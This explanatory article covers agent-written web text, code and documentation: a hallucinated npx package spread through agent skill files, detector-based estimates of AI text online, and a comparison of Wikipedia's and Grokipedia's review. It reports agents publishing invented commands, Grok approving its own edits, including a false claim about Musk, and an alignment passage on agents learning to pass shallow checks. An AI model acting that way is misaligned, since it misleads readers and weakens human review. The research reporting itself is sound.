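# Agent-Written Information: How Unreviewed Code, Documentation and Web Text Become What People and AI Systems Read

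## What unreviewed agent-written information is

Agent-written information is text or code that an AI system has produced and put where others will look things up, such as a web page, an encyclopedia article, a software project or its manual. It is unreviewed when nobody other than its producer has checked it. Since late 2022, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made such text very easy to produce. Other AI systems now read it too, both when they look up pages to answer a question and when they learn from web text during training, so an error on an unchecked page can spread well beyond the people who first read it.

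Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to modernise a software project. The agent also writes a setup guide with one wrong installation command. The developer skims the guide and accepts it, and it appears on the project's public site. A month later, someone else asks a second agent how to install the software. That agent finds the guide through a search tool and repeats the wrong command in a tutorial, which is also published online. Eventually, a company collects both pages to train its next model. In this example, the information goes through writing, review, publication, retrieval and training. The error may be corrected at any point, or never.

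Coding agents both read and write documentation. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) reports that in 557 recorded programming sessions, agents consulted a project's documentation 1,615 times and wrote or edited it 1,401 times.

In one real case, on 17 October 2025, someone added 47 "agent skills", which are instruction files that coding agents load and follow, to a public repository on GitHub, a site where software projects keep their code. A language model had written the skills, and at least two of them contained a command to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. The name looks like a blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, an article for the security company Aikido, Eriksen reported finding the command in 237 repositories. About a hundred were direct copies of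 the original project, one user had put the file into more than thirty repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. Anyone can claim an unused name on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, so an attacker could have published hostile code under that name. Eriksen claimed it first, on 14 January 2026, and kept the package harmless.

The package then drew about 74 downloads on the first day, the usual traffic from registry mirrors and security scanners, and between one and four a day after that. Eriksen infers that the later downloads came from agents following the skill files, but download counts don't identify who requested the package, and Eriksen's firm sells protection against such threats. The case is also an incomplete illustration, because the command spread through people copying files rather than through a search engine, and nothing in the account shows that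 it reached a training set.

Registering the name removed the danger without changing any of the 237 copies, but repairs to such files seldom spread by themselves. Half of all skill files on GitHub are word-for-word copies of another. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) traced who had copied from whom and found that only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit of their source. In earlier work that Seddik cites, 47% to 84% of copies of program code took up security fixes, though a security fix is a stronger reason to update than an ordinary edit. Seddik's counts include skills written by both humans and models, so they describe how people share skill files in general, rather than anything specific to AI text.

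### Agents, assisted text and review

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an agent is an AI system that pursues a goal, often one that a user has set in ordinary language, with tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to. When a chatbot writes a paragraph, a person has to paste it somewhere and will probably read it in the process. An agent can save the file, submit the change or post the page itself, so the text may be saved or published without a person reading it first.

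AI-generated text is written entirely by a language model, while AI-assisted text is written or edited by a person and a model together. The boundary is loose, because assistance ranges from correcting a comma to writing a draft that the person barely changes. Neither label shows how closely anyone read the text before it was published. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many new websites contain such text, and its headline figure covers both kinds together. The estimate relies on a detector, a program that judges from the wording whether a model wrote a passage.

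Review here means a check, before or after publication, by a person or system with the power to reject or correct the material. This includes a developer who reads an agent's guide and could reject it, but not an agent that rereads its own draft. An automated test counts as review only for what it tests, so a link checker will catch a dead address but miss a wrong command. A second AI model can also be a reviewer, although it may make the same mistakes as the first.

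Outsiders often find it hard to establish whether a review took place, and a missing record suggests that none did but does not prove it. Eriksen saw "no apparent human review" of the 47 skills. A second Aikido article on the same episode says that no human reviewed the output "or at least didn't test it", which is a different and weaker claim. Project histories are also ambiguous. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 files that a person edited after an agent, and in 41 of them the person had deleted nothing. The agent's text may have been fine, or nobody may have looked at it. The study did not cover the review discussions that might have shown which.

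### Who wrote it, whether it is true, whether anyone checked

People arguing about AI text tend to treat these questions as one, though the answers can easily differ. Amazon has a system of agents that looks for gaps in its technical documentation and drafts repairs, which people review before customers see them. Masoero (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested whether the repairs helped by having an agent answer the same support ticket before and after a repair. Judges who did not know which answer was which preferred the later one in 71.4% of 35 cases. The sample is small and preference is not a measure of accuracy, but the result gives no reason to think that AI authorship spoils text that people then check.

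Human authorship never guaranteed review either. Most blog posts, forum comments and product reviews went online without a second reader. Even official manuals could contain the same mistake as the skill files. Eriksen reports in *npx Confusion* that in July 2025 the documentation of MikroORM, a database tool, told readers to run a package that nobody had ever registered. Eriksen does not say who or what wrote that page, but the result for a reader who ran the command was the same either way.

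A text can mislead without containing a false sentence. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of agents as writers of user documentation, graded seven agent set-ups and found invented content in 6.1% of submissions. In 30.1%, the agent had edited the first plausible page and missed other pages that the same change affected. Checking only the submitted text, line by line, can catch invented content but not the missed pages. A page that is correct when published can also be wrong a year later, so a past review doesn't show that the page is still correct.

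Dolezal and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the monthly share of AI text on the web and the rate of false statements. They had only about 33 monthly samples, so they could have missed a modest effect. Still, the finding rules out equating AI-written text with false text.

### How people checked writing when writing was slow

Book publishers and newspapers had editors who could reject a text, send it back or have its facts checked before readers saw it. The publisher was responsible for what it printed and could be sued over it. Scientific journals added peer review, in which an editor asks a few researchers in the same field to recommend accepting, revising or rejecting a manuscript. *Nature* has required peer review only since 1973. Reviewers judge whether the methods support the conclusions, but they rarely repeat the experiment.

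Wikipedia, which opened in 2001, reversed the order of review and publication. Anyone can change almost any article, and the change appears at once and is checked afterwards. Volunteers follow a running list of recent edits, keep watchlists of articles they care about, and can undo a bad edit in seconds. New articles on the English Wikipedia also go through a check called new pages patrol. Wikipedia asks search engines not to list a new article until a patroller has marked it as reviewed or ninety days have passed.

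Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, relies on its readers to judge answers. Their votes move an answer up or down the page, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. The score combines votes from people who ran the code with votes from people who only liked how it looked.

Software teams were reading each other's code long before that, and IBM held formal inspection meetings in the 1970s. In today's open-source projects a change usually arrives as a pull request, a proposal that others can discuss, reject or merge into the project. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads the old and new lines side by side while automated tests run.

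All of these arrangements let some bad material through. Journals have published fraud, hoaxes have stayed on Wikipedia for years, and maintainers approve changes from people they trust without checking them closely. The arrangements worked as well as they did partly because writing took time, though nobody had planned this as a safeguard. A contributor who needed a day to draft an article could not submit fifty in a morning, so the few, mostly unpaid reviewers could roughly keep up.

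Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, argue that when a document takes real time to write, its quality, style and completeness help readers decide how far to trust it. A careless writer would not normally spend two days on a long guide with worked examples, so readers could use length and polish to tell careful writers from careless ones, though imperfectly, before checking any claims. Once either kind of writer can generate such a guide in a minute, its length and polish are almost no evidence of care. Mitra and colleagues call their own treatment incomplete and speculative, and these cues were never strong, since people wrote confident, polished nonsense long before language models. But readers could use them without extra work, and the checks that might replace them take somebody's time.

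### Retrieval, pretraining and alignment

Retrieval is one of two ways AI systems take in published text. While answering, the system looks up documents and gives them to the model, which writes a reply from them. Mitra and colleagues compare this to the children's game of telephone. The model, rather than the reader, now judges whether a page is relevant and trustworthy. Its summary may add errors, and few readers open the page to check.

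Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training, completed long before anyone asks it a question. The model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection drawn largely from the web. Dolezal and colleagues point out that models trained on recent web pages will unavoidably take in a lot of AI text.

An error is easier to correct when a system retrieves the text than when a model learned it in pretraining. If the owner of the faulty setup guide fixes the command, a system that retrieves the guide afresh will read the corrected version the next time someone asks. A model that learned the faulty command in pretraining stores it in billions of numerical settings, and fixing the page doesn't change those settings until the developer trains the model again.

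Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, rather than a substitute that scores well. Unreviewed information might be an alignment problem in two ways. First, a developer wants a correct guide, but training and review can reward only a guide that passes whatever check exists. If that check is a glance, an agent may learn to write guides that look correct at a glance. Second, agent-written text may affect later models through pretraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that models learn from their pretraining text how an "AI assistant" behaves, and that later training may leave some of those lessons in place. If so, later models will learn that role partly from what today's agents publish. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and Dolezal and colleagues instead expect the later training stages, including alignment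 training, to be largely unaffected because they mostly use newly made data.

### The Dead Internet Theory

Worry about a web without people is older than ChatGPT. According to The Week's *What is the dead internet theory?*, versions of it had circulated on forums such as 4chan since the late 2010s. In January 2021, a user called IlluminatiPirate gave it a name and a fixed form in a long post, "Dead Internet Theory: Most of the Internet is Fake", on a small forum called Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe. In the passage that Boing Boing's *The weird new conspiracy theory that the Internet has been dead* (2021) reproduces, IlluminatiPirate claimed that the internet died in 2016 or early 2017 and is now "empty and devoid of people", with AI making much of the supposedly human content and bots spreading it. The user believed the United States government was behind this and was deliberately deceiving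 the whole population.

*The 'Dead-Internet Theory' Is Wrong but Feels True* (Tiffany, 2021), an article in *The Atlantic*, brought the theory to a wide public that September. It opened with an example of what made the theory tempting, a set of Twitter accounts with near-identical names and pictures that all posted variations on "i hate texting" and collected tens of thousands of likes. The journal *The New Atlantis* called the theory fun but "not true, at least not yet".

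People now often use the phrase "dead internet" loosely, for any feeling that bots have taken over, and confuse it with findings about other things. For example, Dolezal and colleagues estimate that AI-generated or AI-assisted text appeared on roughly 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. That figure covers only new sites, includes pages that a person helped to write, and does not measure how many accounts or visitors are bots. The timing does not fit the theory either, since the same method puts the share at about zero before ChatGPT's release, some six years after the internet supposedly died (though a detector for language-model text may well miss older and cruder bots). Dolezal and colleagues also attribute the growth of AI text to financial motives, whereas the forum post alleged a plot.

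## How much of the web AI writes

Published estimates of AI's share of web text range from about 10% to about 50%, mostly because they count different things. Prevalence, the share of all existing pages that contain AI text, is usually well below the share among new pages because it includes pages written ten years ago and never updated. Both numbers also depend on whether AI-assisted text counts as AI text.

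Most of the measurements start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes a snapshot of public web pages about once a month. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common AI-written text was across 71 snapshots and all languages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, covered only English pages. Dolezal and colleagues sampled new pages from the Internet Archive instead. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026 by the digital marketing agency Graphite, covered new articles. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole websites and counted a site as AI-written only if a model had written most or all of its prose.

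| Study | Sample | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages, January 2019 to August 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English | About 24% of all pages, August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages, January 2021 to July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% of all pages and 35% of dated pages published since ChatGPT, July 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the archive, one per site, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram v3 | About 35% of new sites, mid-2025 |
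| Graphite | 55,400 English articles and listicles, January 2020 to March 2026 | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | About 50% of new articles, level since early 2025 |
| He and Govindan | 117,069 sites with English prose, January 2020 to July 2026 | Binoculars, on 15 pages per site | 20.9% of sites, January to July 2026 |

Four of the five studies use detectors from one company, Pangram. Any flaw those detectors share would affect all four estimates, so the agreement between them is weaker support than it looks. Pangram also gave two of the teams, Visokay's and Dolezal's, free or subsidised use of its paid detector, though both teams state that the company had no influence on their work.

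He and Govindan provide a useful cross-check because they use Binoculars, an open program that scores how predictable a text is to language models. It often errs on a single page, so they ran it on 15 pages per site and classified each site from the spread of scores. In tests on sites of known authorship, the method mislabelled 0.12% of the human-written sites and missed about 2% of the AI-generated ones. By this measure, the share of sites dominated by AI text rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in 2026. Binoculars often fails to recognise text from the newest models, so He and Govindan call their figure a lower bound. That bound applies only to sites with plenty of prose. Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 1.3 million sites they sampled had 15 suitable English pages, and the count excludes the rest, such as a restaurant site with only a menu and an address.

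### New pages and new articles

Dolezal and colleagues count an address as a new website if the Internet Archive first captured it in a given month, with at most one address per site. An old site with a new page can therefore count as new, and a site that publishes a thousand generated pages in a month counts once. They ran the detector on the longest paragraph of each page, if it had at least 100 words.

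Bestvater and colleagues also found 35%, using a different method. They looked at pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code. In its methodology, the Pew Research Center describes the result as broadly in line with that of Dolezal and colleagues, but the exact match is partly luck. Dolezal's figure covers pages new to the archive around mid-2025, while Bestvater's pools more than three and a half years of dated pages, many of them from 2023, when AI text was much rarer. A sample of pages from mid-2026 alone would presumably have given more than 35%.

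Graphite's figure is higher than Pew's because it covers the kind of page that people most often ask a model to write. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, Graphite's sample contains only articles and listicles with a publication date and at least 100 words. Search Engine Journal attributes most of the gap to this restriction, since Pew's sample also includes forums, home pages and category pages. Graphite's definition of AI text narrows the gap, because it counts an article only when most of the text looks AI-written or AI-assisted, while Pew also counts text with lighter AI editing.

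The choice of detector mattered much less. Graphite's earlier study, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, used a single detector, and its figures were on average 3.3 points higher than the later ones.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector wrongly flags some human pages, and the share it flags is its false-positive rate. It also misses some AI pages, and the share it catches is its sensitivity. The flagged share of a sample is therefore the true AI share times the sensitivity, plus the human share times the false-positive rate. Solving for the true share gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

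true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector with a 2% false-positive rate flags 100 of 1,000 pages as AI-written. If its sensitivity is 80%, the true share of AI-written pages is (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 10.3%. About 18 of the 100 flags are wrong, but the detector has also missed about 20 AI-written pages, so the errors nearly cancel. If its sensitivity is only 60%, the true share is 13.8%. Researchers can't determine the sensitivity from the flagged pages alone.

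A flagged share close to the detector's false-positive rate is almost no evidence of AI writing. In the first half of 2026, Bestvater and colleagues flagged about five of their 669 .gov pages (0.76%). The same detector had flagged 0.41% in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Of the four teams that used Pangram, only Visokay and colleagues corrected for both false positives and false negatives. To estimate the false-positive rate, they ran Open Pangram on web snapshots from before 2022, when hardly any page could have come from a modern language model, and counted every flag as an error. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages. To check that these were errors, the team ran Pangram's stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two.

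Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it requires texts known to come from a model, and collections of such texts may not resemble the web. Open Pangram detected 72% of the AI-written English texts in one standard collection, but only 36% of the non-English texts in another, which were produced by models from around 2023. Visokay and colleagues excluded a third collection because it overlapped with the detector's training data. Including it would have raised the estimated sensitivity for English from 72.5% to 89.9% and, they estimate, led them to understate prevalence by about a fifth.

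In recent snapshots, Binoculars, the second detector, flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, so the 24% figure depends mainly on Open Pangram. This low overlap is somewhat at odds with the good results He and Govindan got from Binoculars, although they used it only on longer prose and never relied on it to classify individual pages.

### Why one study finds 10% and another 24%

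Bestvater and colleagues and Visokay and colleagues used the same open detector and the same archive, one month apart. The languages they covered cannot explain the gap between their estimates, because the gap is wider when only English pages are compared. For those pages, the estimate is 10% in the first study and 32.8% in the second. The second study's estimate for pages with no English is 17.0%.

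Correcting for the detector's errors raises the 10% estimate only to 12.6%, still well below 33%. This correction assumes a sensitivity of 72.5% and a false-positive rate of about 1%, the share of pre-ChatGPT pages in Pew's sample that Open Pangram flagged. The corrected estimate would reach 33% only if the detector missed about seven in ten AI pages.

Most of the gap seems to come from the text each team gave the detector. Visokay and colleagues first stripped out menus, footers and other repeated text, then dropped every page with fewer than 500 characters left, which removed 42% of the archive's captures. Bestvater and colleagues gave the detector the body text of each page unchanged. A shop page that lists only product names and prices therefore counts toward Pew's total, almost certainly as a page without AI text, but is left out of the other study. Page length also matters, since Visokay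 and colleagues put the share at 30.2% for pages of 300 words or more and 15.2% for pages under 150 words.

Visokay and colleagues also estimated what their own detector would flag if they kept every English capture and skipped the stripping, and got roughly 13% to 19%. Pew's 10% is below this range, although they write that the range "brackets" it. The detection threshold probably explains some of the remaining gap. The Pew Research Center set its threshold to agree with a commercial version of Pangram. At that threshold, the detector flagged about 1% of old English pages, compared with 4.5% for Visokay and colleagues, though the stripping may also have contributed to that difference.

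The higher figure is the better estimate for text that people look things up in, because it is a share of only the pages with something to read. Its accuracy depends on a detector threshold that nobody has checked against web pages of known authorship.

### New articles have levelled off while the total keeps rising

In Graphite's data, the AI share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. But Visokay and colleagues find that the prevalence of AI-written text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and has risen faster since then, by 8.1 points a year.

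The share of all web pages that contain AI text can keep rising even if the share among new pages stays level. In a hypothetical web of 100 pages, 11 contain AI text, roughly the real web's share in January 2025 by Visokay's figures. Each year 20 pages disappear at random and 20 new ones replace them, half with AI text. About 19 of the 100 pages contain AI text after one year, and about 25 after two. The yearly gain shrinks from about eight pages to six, so the overall share cannot keep accelerating while the share among new pages is level. Part of the speed-up may date from before the plateau, because the AI share of new articles was still climbing in 2023 and 2024.

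AI text may also be spreading in places that Graphite leaves out, such as product pages, business home pages and languages other than English. In Visokay's data, the growth of AI text on bilingual pages rose from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points a year. Because these pages make up a quarter of all pages, they account for nearly half of the overall acceleration. But Open Pangram also did worst on bilingual pages, and wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the old ones as AI-written. Language tags can pick up the language of a menu or footer, so many "bilingual" pages may have their main text in one language and only a little English elsewhere on the page.

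A rise in flags after 2022 can mean that there is more AI text or that the detector flags more human text, and the web data alone cannot separate the two. Visokay and colleagues assume that the detector's error rates changed once, at the start of the ChatGPT era, and then stayed constant. In a pilot on a smaller sample, they let the false-positive rate vary from one snapshot to the next. In that model, which fitted the data about as well, detector error accounted for the late rise in flags, and the estimated prevalence of AI text fell towards the end, to between 9% and 22%. The false-positive rate could drift somewhat if people pick up phrasing from chatbots. The drift would have to be large to account for the whole rise, but the estimated acceleration depends on the assumption of constant error rates, which the team could not test.

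Pew's uncorrected figures for .com pages also grew faster in the second year, rising from 3.8% in early 2024 to 5.5% in early 2025 and 9.4% in early 2026. The speed-up therefore doesn't come from the elaborate statistical model. But Bestvater and colleagues used the same detector, so a change in its error rate over time could still explain the speed-up.

### Well-linked sites carry less AI text

Visokay and colleagues also sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a site highly when many high-scoring sites link to it. The score can be read as the share of time that a reader who clicks links at random would spend on the site. The top tier has a few hundred domains, including those of Harvard, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The bottom two tiers hold 99% of all domains, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a German hair salon and a dog-walking service in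 Louisville.

In August 2026, 27.5% of pages in the lowest tier contained AI text, compared with 11.6% in the top tier. Giving every tier the same mix of languages, page lengths and domain types (such as .com and .edu) barely changes the gap, at 26.7% compared with 11.1%. The two lowest tiers supplied 78.8% of the growth since December 2021, but they also hold 70.5% of the pages.

The study doesn't show why poorly linked sites use more AI text. A small business with no writer on staff might use a text generator, and so might someone who mass-produces pages for money. Researchers He and Govindan find signs of the second motive. Sites dominated by AI text are more likely than other sites to sell goods or services, many share an owner, and they do less to bring visitors back.

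The 24% figure overstates the share of AI-written pages people come across, because people don't pick pages at random. The top tier has about 4% of pages but gets 30% of the time of the imaginary reader who clicks links. A rough calculation from the published tiers, weighting them by that time instead of by page count, gives a figure between 16% and 21%.

Readers mostly find web pages by searching. In 2025, He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to queries through Bing and found that AI text dominated 13.6% of the sites they could classify in the results. For about two-thirds of the queries, at least one such site appeared in the top 20, though few people read that far down. TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*, an article about Graphite's earlier study, reports that most AI-generated articles did not appear in Google results or ChatGPT answers. Search engines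 seem to filter out much of this material but leave enough that someone who looks up instructions every day will see it regularly.

None of these studies covers everything people read online. Common Crawl cannot reach apps or pages behind a login, which excludes much of social media, and the 500-character minimum leaves out single posts and comments. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), some paywalled sites also block Common Crawl, and people presumably wrote most of what those sites publish.

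### Six tests of what AI text does to the web

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common worries about AI text. For each worry, they measured a property of the pages sampled each month and checked whether it rose or fell with that month's AI share. They also surveyed roughly 300 US adults per worry to find out whether they believed it. The p-value in the table is the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as the one observed.

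| Worry | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI share | p-value | Adults who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas become more alike | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | 60.9% |
| False claims become more common | Share of checked claims that evidence contradicts | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75.1% |
| Tone becomes falsely cheerful | Share of pages that a classifier rates as positive | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72.0% |
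| Pages stop linking to sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 69.9% |
| Pages get longer and emptier | How far file compression shrinks the text | −0.02 | 0.89 | 60.7% |
| Writing styles converge | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83.0% |

(The survey answers on false claims add up to 110%, so at least one of those percentages is a misprint.)

Only the results on similarity and tone are statistically significant, and both remain so after a standard adjustment for running six tests. The monthly correlations are weak evidence, because the AI share rose through most of the period and would correlate with anything else that was rising. But Dolezal and colleagues also compared the pages directly. AI pages scored much higher for positive sentiment, averaging 0.70 against 0.34 for the others. Their similarity score was about a third higher, at 0.070 against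 0.053, but identical texts would score 1, so the pages within each group still have very little in common.

The null result on style is weak evidence, because three-character sequences reflect a page's subject as well as its style and are a crude way to detect turns of phrase. Bestvater and colleagues counted specific writing habits on dated pages published since ChatGPT's release and found clear changes between early 2023 and early 2026. Em dashes roughly doubled, from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled, though they are still rare.

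The result on false claims, which people care about most, comes from the smallest sample. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, picked up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 recruited annotators searched for evidence on them. Each annotator handled five pages, so the sample was at most 250 pages over 33 months, or seven or eight a month. The other measures could use far larger samples, since the team aimed to collect 10,000 addresses a month. Annotators took 41 minutes on average to check up to 25 claims, so they often spent less than two minutes on each.

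The test is also indirect, because it checks whether months with more AI text had more false claims instead of comparing the error rates of AI pages and human pages. With about 33 months of data, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.34 to be statistically significant, and an AI share that never went much above a third can have only a limited effect on the monthly average.

Dolezal and colleagues could not have detected some false statements. The model had instructions to skip opinions, predictions and vague statements, and a claim counted as an error only when an annotator found reliable evidence against it. If annotators found nothing either way, they marked the claim "Not Enough Evidence", which did not count as an error. For example, a generated review of a vacuum cleaner that nobody had used could include an invented battery life and an invented happy customer without either counting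 as an error.

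## Encyclopedias and question-and-answer sites

Wikipedia has rules for claims that nobody can disprove, such as an invented battery life for a vacuum cleaner. Its verifiability policy requires editors to base statements on reliable published sources, and anyone may delete a statement that has none. A second policy, "no original research", bars editors from adding their own conclusions. Neither rule guarantees truth, because published sources are sometimes wrong, but someone who knows nothing about vacuum cleaners can use them to check a claim and remove it if it has no source.

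In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, a rival to Wikipedia whose articles come from xAI's language model, Grok. These articles also have citations, often hundreds of them, but readers cannot remove a sentence themselves, even if its source is bad.

### Who can reject a claim

When a Wikipedia editor adds a sentence about an old lawsuit to a politician's biography and cites a newspaper, a program may undo the edit within seconds if it looks like vandalism. Bots already made about 16% of edits by 2009, according to *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026). A patroller can also undo the edit, and so can any reader who opens the newspaper article and finds no mention of the lawsuit. If the editor puts the sentence back, the two sides are supposed to discuss the dispute on the article's talk page, which anyone can read and join. Administrators can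 lock the page or block people who keep reverting each other, but their opinion about the lawsuit carries no extra weight. The page history keeps nearly every version and shows which account made each change.

Grok writes each Grokipedia article or adapts it from Wikipedia, and chooses the sources. It later rechecks the article, and the page shows the time of the last check. A reader who spots an error can highlight the passage and submit a correction through a form, which Grok accepts or rejects.

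| Stage | Who can reject a claim on Wikipedia | Who can reject it on Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Before it appears | Usually nobody | Grok, which also wrote it |
| Soon afterwards | Patrollers, bots and any reader | Grok, when it rechecks the article |
| When a reader objects | Other editors, after a public discussion | Grok, after reading the reader's form |
| When the objector disagrees with the outcome | A wider group of editors, on a public noticeboard | Grok, if the reader submits the form again |

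Grok both writes and checks entries, so its fact check doesn't count as a review, but it does reject some suggestions. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that by early 2026 Grok was making more than three-quarters of all suggestions, and that it accepted two-thirds of its own, compared with 70% of those from people. These rates don't show whether it rejected the right ones. On 31 January, it proposed adding to Musk's entry that the Jeffrey Epstein files had never mentioned him, although a batch released the day before mentioned him several times.

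Review of suggested edits can also stop entirely. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions after late April 2026. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including several reporting that SpaceX had gone public in June. The edit log was also unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, many suggestions it had marked as accepted appeared as rejected, although in several cases the article had kept the change.

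ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026) reported on 1 October that edits had resumed. Rechecking was still uneven around that time. Mynet's *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti*, a Turkish news report, noted that Grok had checked Barack Obama's entry two days earlier but Honolulu's about seven months earlier. Wikipedia articles also become outdated, especially obscure ones, but no single company controls whether its volunteers keep editing, and readers can replace outdated figures themselves.

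### What the studies of Grokipedia measured

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 883,858 of Grokipedia's 885,279 initial entries within three days of its launch and matched them by title with Wikipedia articles. They found that 56% of the entries carried a notice that the text was adapted from Wikipedia. To compare the texts, they split each article into overlapping passages, used a small model to turn each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how close the lists were. Entries with the notice had an average similarity of 0.90 to Wikipedia, and those without it 0.77.

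A score of 0.77 doesn't mean that 77% of the words match, and any two articles about the same power station will score fairly high. But some text was clearly copied. Grokipedia's entry on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India had no such notice, yet it reproduced Wikipedia's text, including the grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

Grokipedia's sources differed from Wikipedia's more than its text did. Wikipedia's editors have rated the reliability of about 880 frequently discussed websites. Sites they rate "generally unreliable" made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9% of Wikipedia's. Sites on their blacklist were cited in 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles and 0.6% of Wikipedia's. The second comparison exaggerates the difference because Grokipedia's articles are longer and cite about twice as many sources, so each has more chances to include a blacklisted one. Blacklisted sites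 made up only 0.1% of Grokipedia's citations and 0.04% of Wikipedia's.

A list by Wikipedia's editors will also favour Wikipedia, and Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, the commercial arm of the foundation that operates Wikipedia. But a separate set of reliability scores, built from several expert ratings of news sites, gave a similar result. Neither list rates most of the sites the two encyclopedias cite.

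Grokipedia sometimes cites Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to conversations that users of X, Musk's social network, had with the chatbot and then shared. One, cited to support a sentence in the entry on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, begins with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok described its findings as partly "speculative". By September 2026, Mehdizadeh and colleagues also found 269 citations to Grokipedia, in 29 of the 1,000 articles they examined.

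Mehdizadeh and colleagues used a language model to sort nearly 600,000 citations by type of source, from 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-revised articles and their Grokipedia counterparts. Academic work made up 26.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 9.9% of Grokipedia's. A larger share of Grokipedia's citations went to user-generated material, such as posts and personal blogs (6.6%, compared with 1.4% on Wikipedia), and to publications by campaign groups and think tanks (11.8%, compared with 4.3%). Two human coders agreed with the model on nearly all the easy cases but often disagreed with each other on the hard ones, so the large gaps are more reliable than the small ones.

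These results seem to contradict the earlier study, in which Grokipedia had more academic websites among its 100 most-cited sites (19 against Wikipedia's two) and more citations overall. The studies' methods partly explain the difference. Wikipedia often cites a scholarly book without a link, or through a scan on Google Books or the Internet Archive. A count of websites misses the book or attributes it to the host site, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues counted it as academic. Their sample also consists of articles that Wikipedians have worked on for years and filled with references. Tech Policy Press' *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again* points out that Grokipedia relies on what is available on the open web. That would also explain why it cites fewer books.

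Mohammadi and Yasseri's *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, which Trinity College Dublin announced in 2026, compared nearly 18,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited pages with their Grokipedia counterparts. According to Mehdizadeh and colleagues, about a third of the Grokipedia entries closely resembled Wikipedia's and the rest differed substantially. The rewritten entries were longer than Wikipedia's and had fewer references per word. On religion, history, and literature and art, they cited news outlets further to the right.

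Other studies of slant had mostly similar findings. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used language models to judge articles about politicians and found more ideological bias in Grokipedia's. But *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) mapped which people and groups each article described as acting on which others, and found these relationships largely the same in both encyclopedias. The differences were in tone, with more praise or more conflict on some topics.

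Most of these comparisons use Wikipedia as the baseline, but Wikipedia is not perfectly neutral. Vlahos and colleagues cite earlier research in which its articles associated right-of-centre public figures with somewhat more negative sentiment. A shift to the right of Wikipedia could therefore be closer to neutral or well past it, and the choice of news outlets alone doesn't show which.

### Is Grokipedia accurate?

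The Grokipedia studies did not check articles' claims, so they don't measure accuracy. Mehdizadeh and colleagues acknowledge this about their categories. A think-tank report can be right where a journal article is wrong, and a citation to an excellent source may not support the sentence it is attached to. *Nature* did check claims in 2005, when it sent experts 42 pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without telling them which was which. The experts found about four errors per Wikipedia article and three per Britannica article, though Britannica disputed the method.

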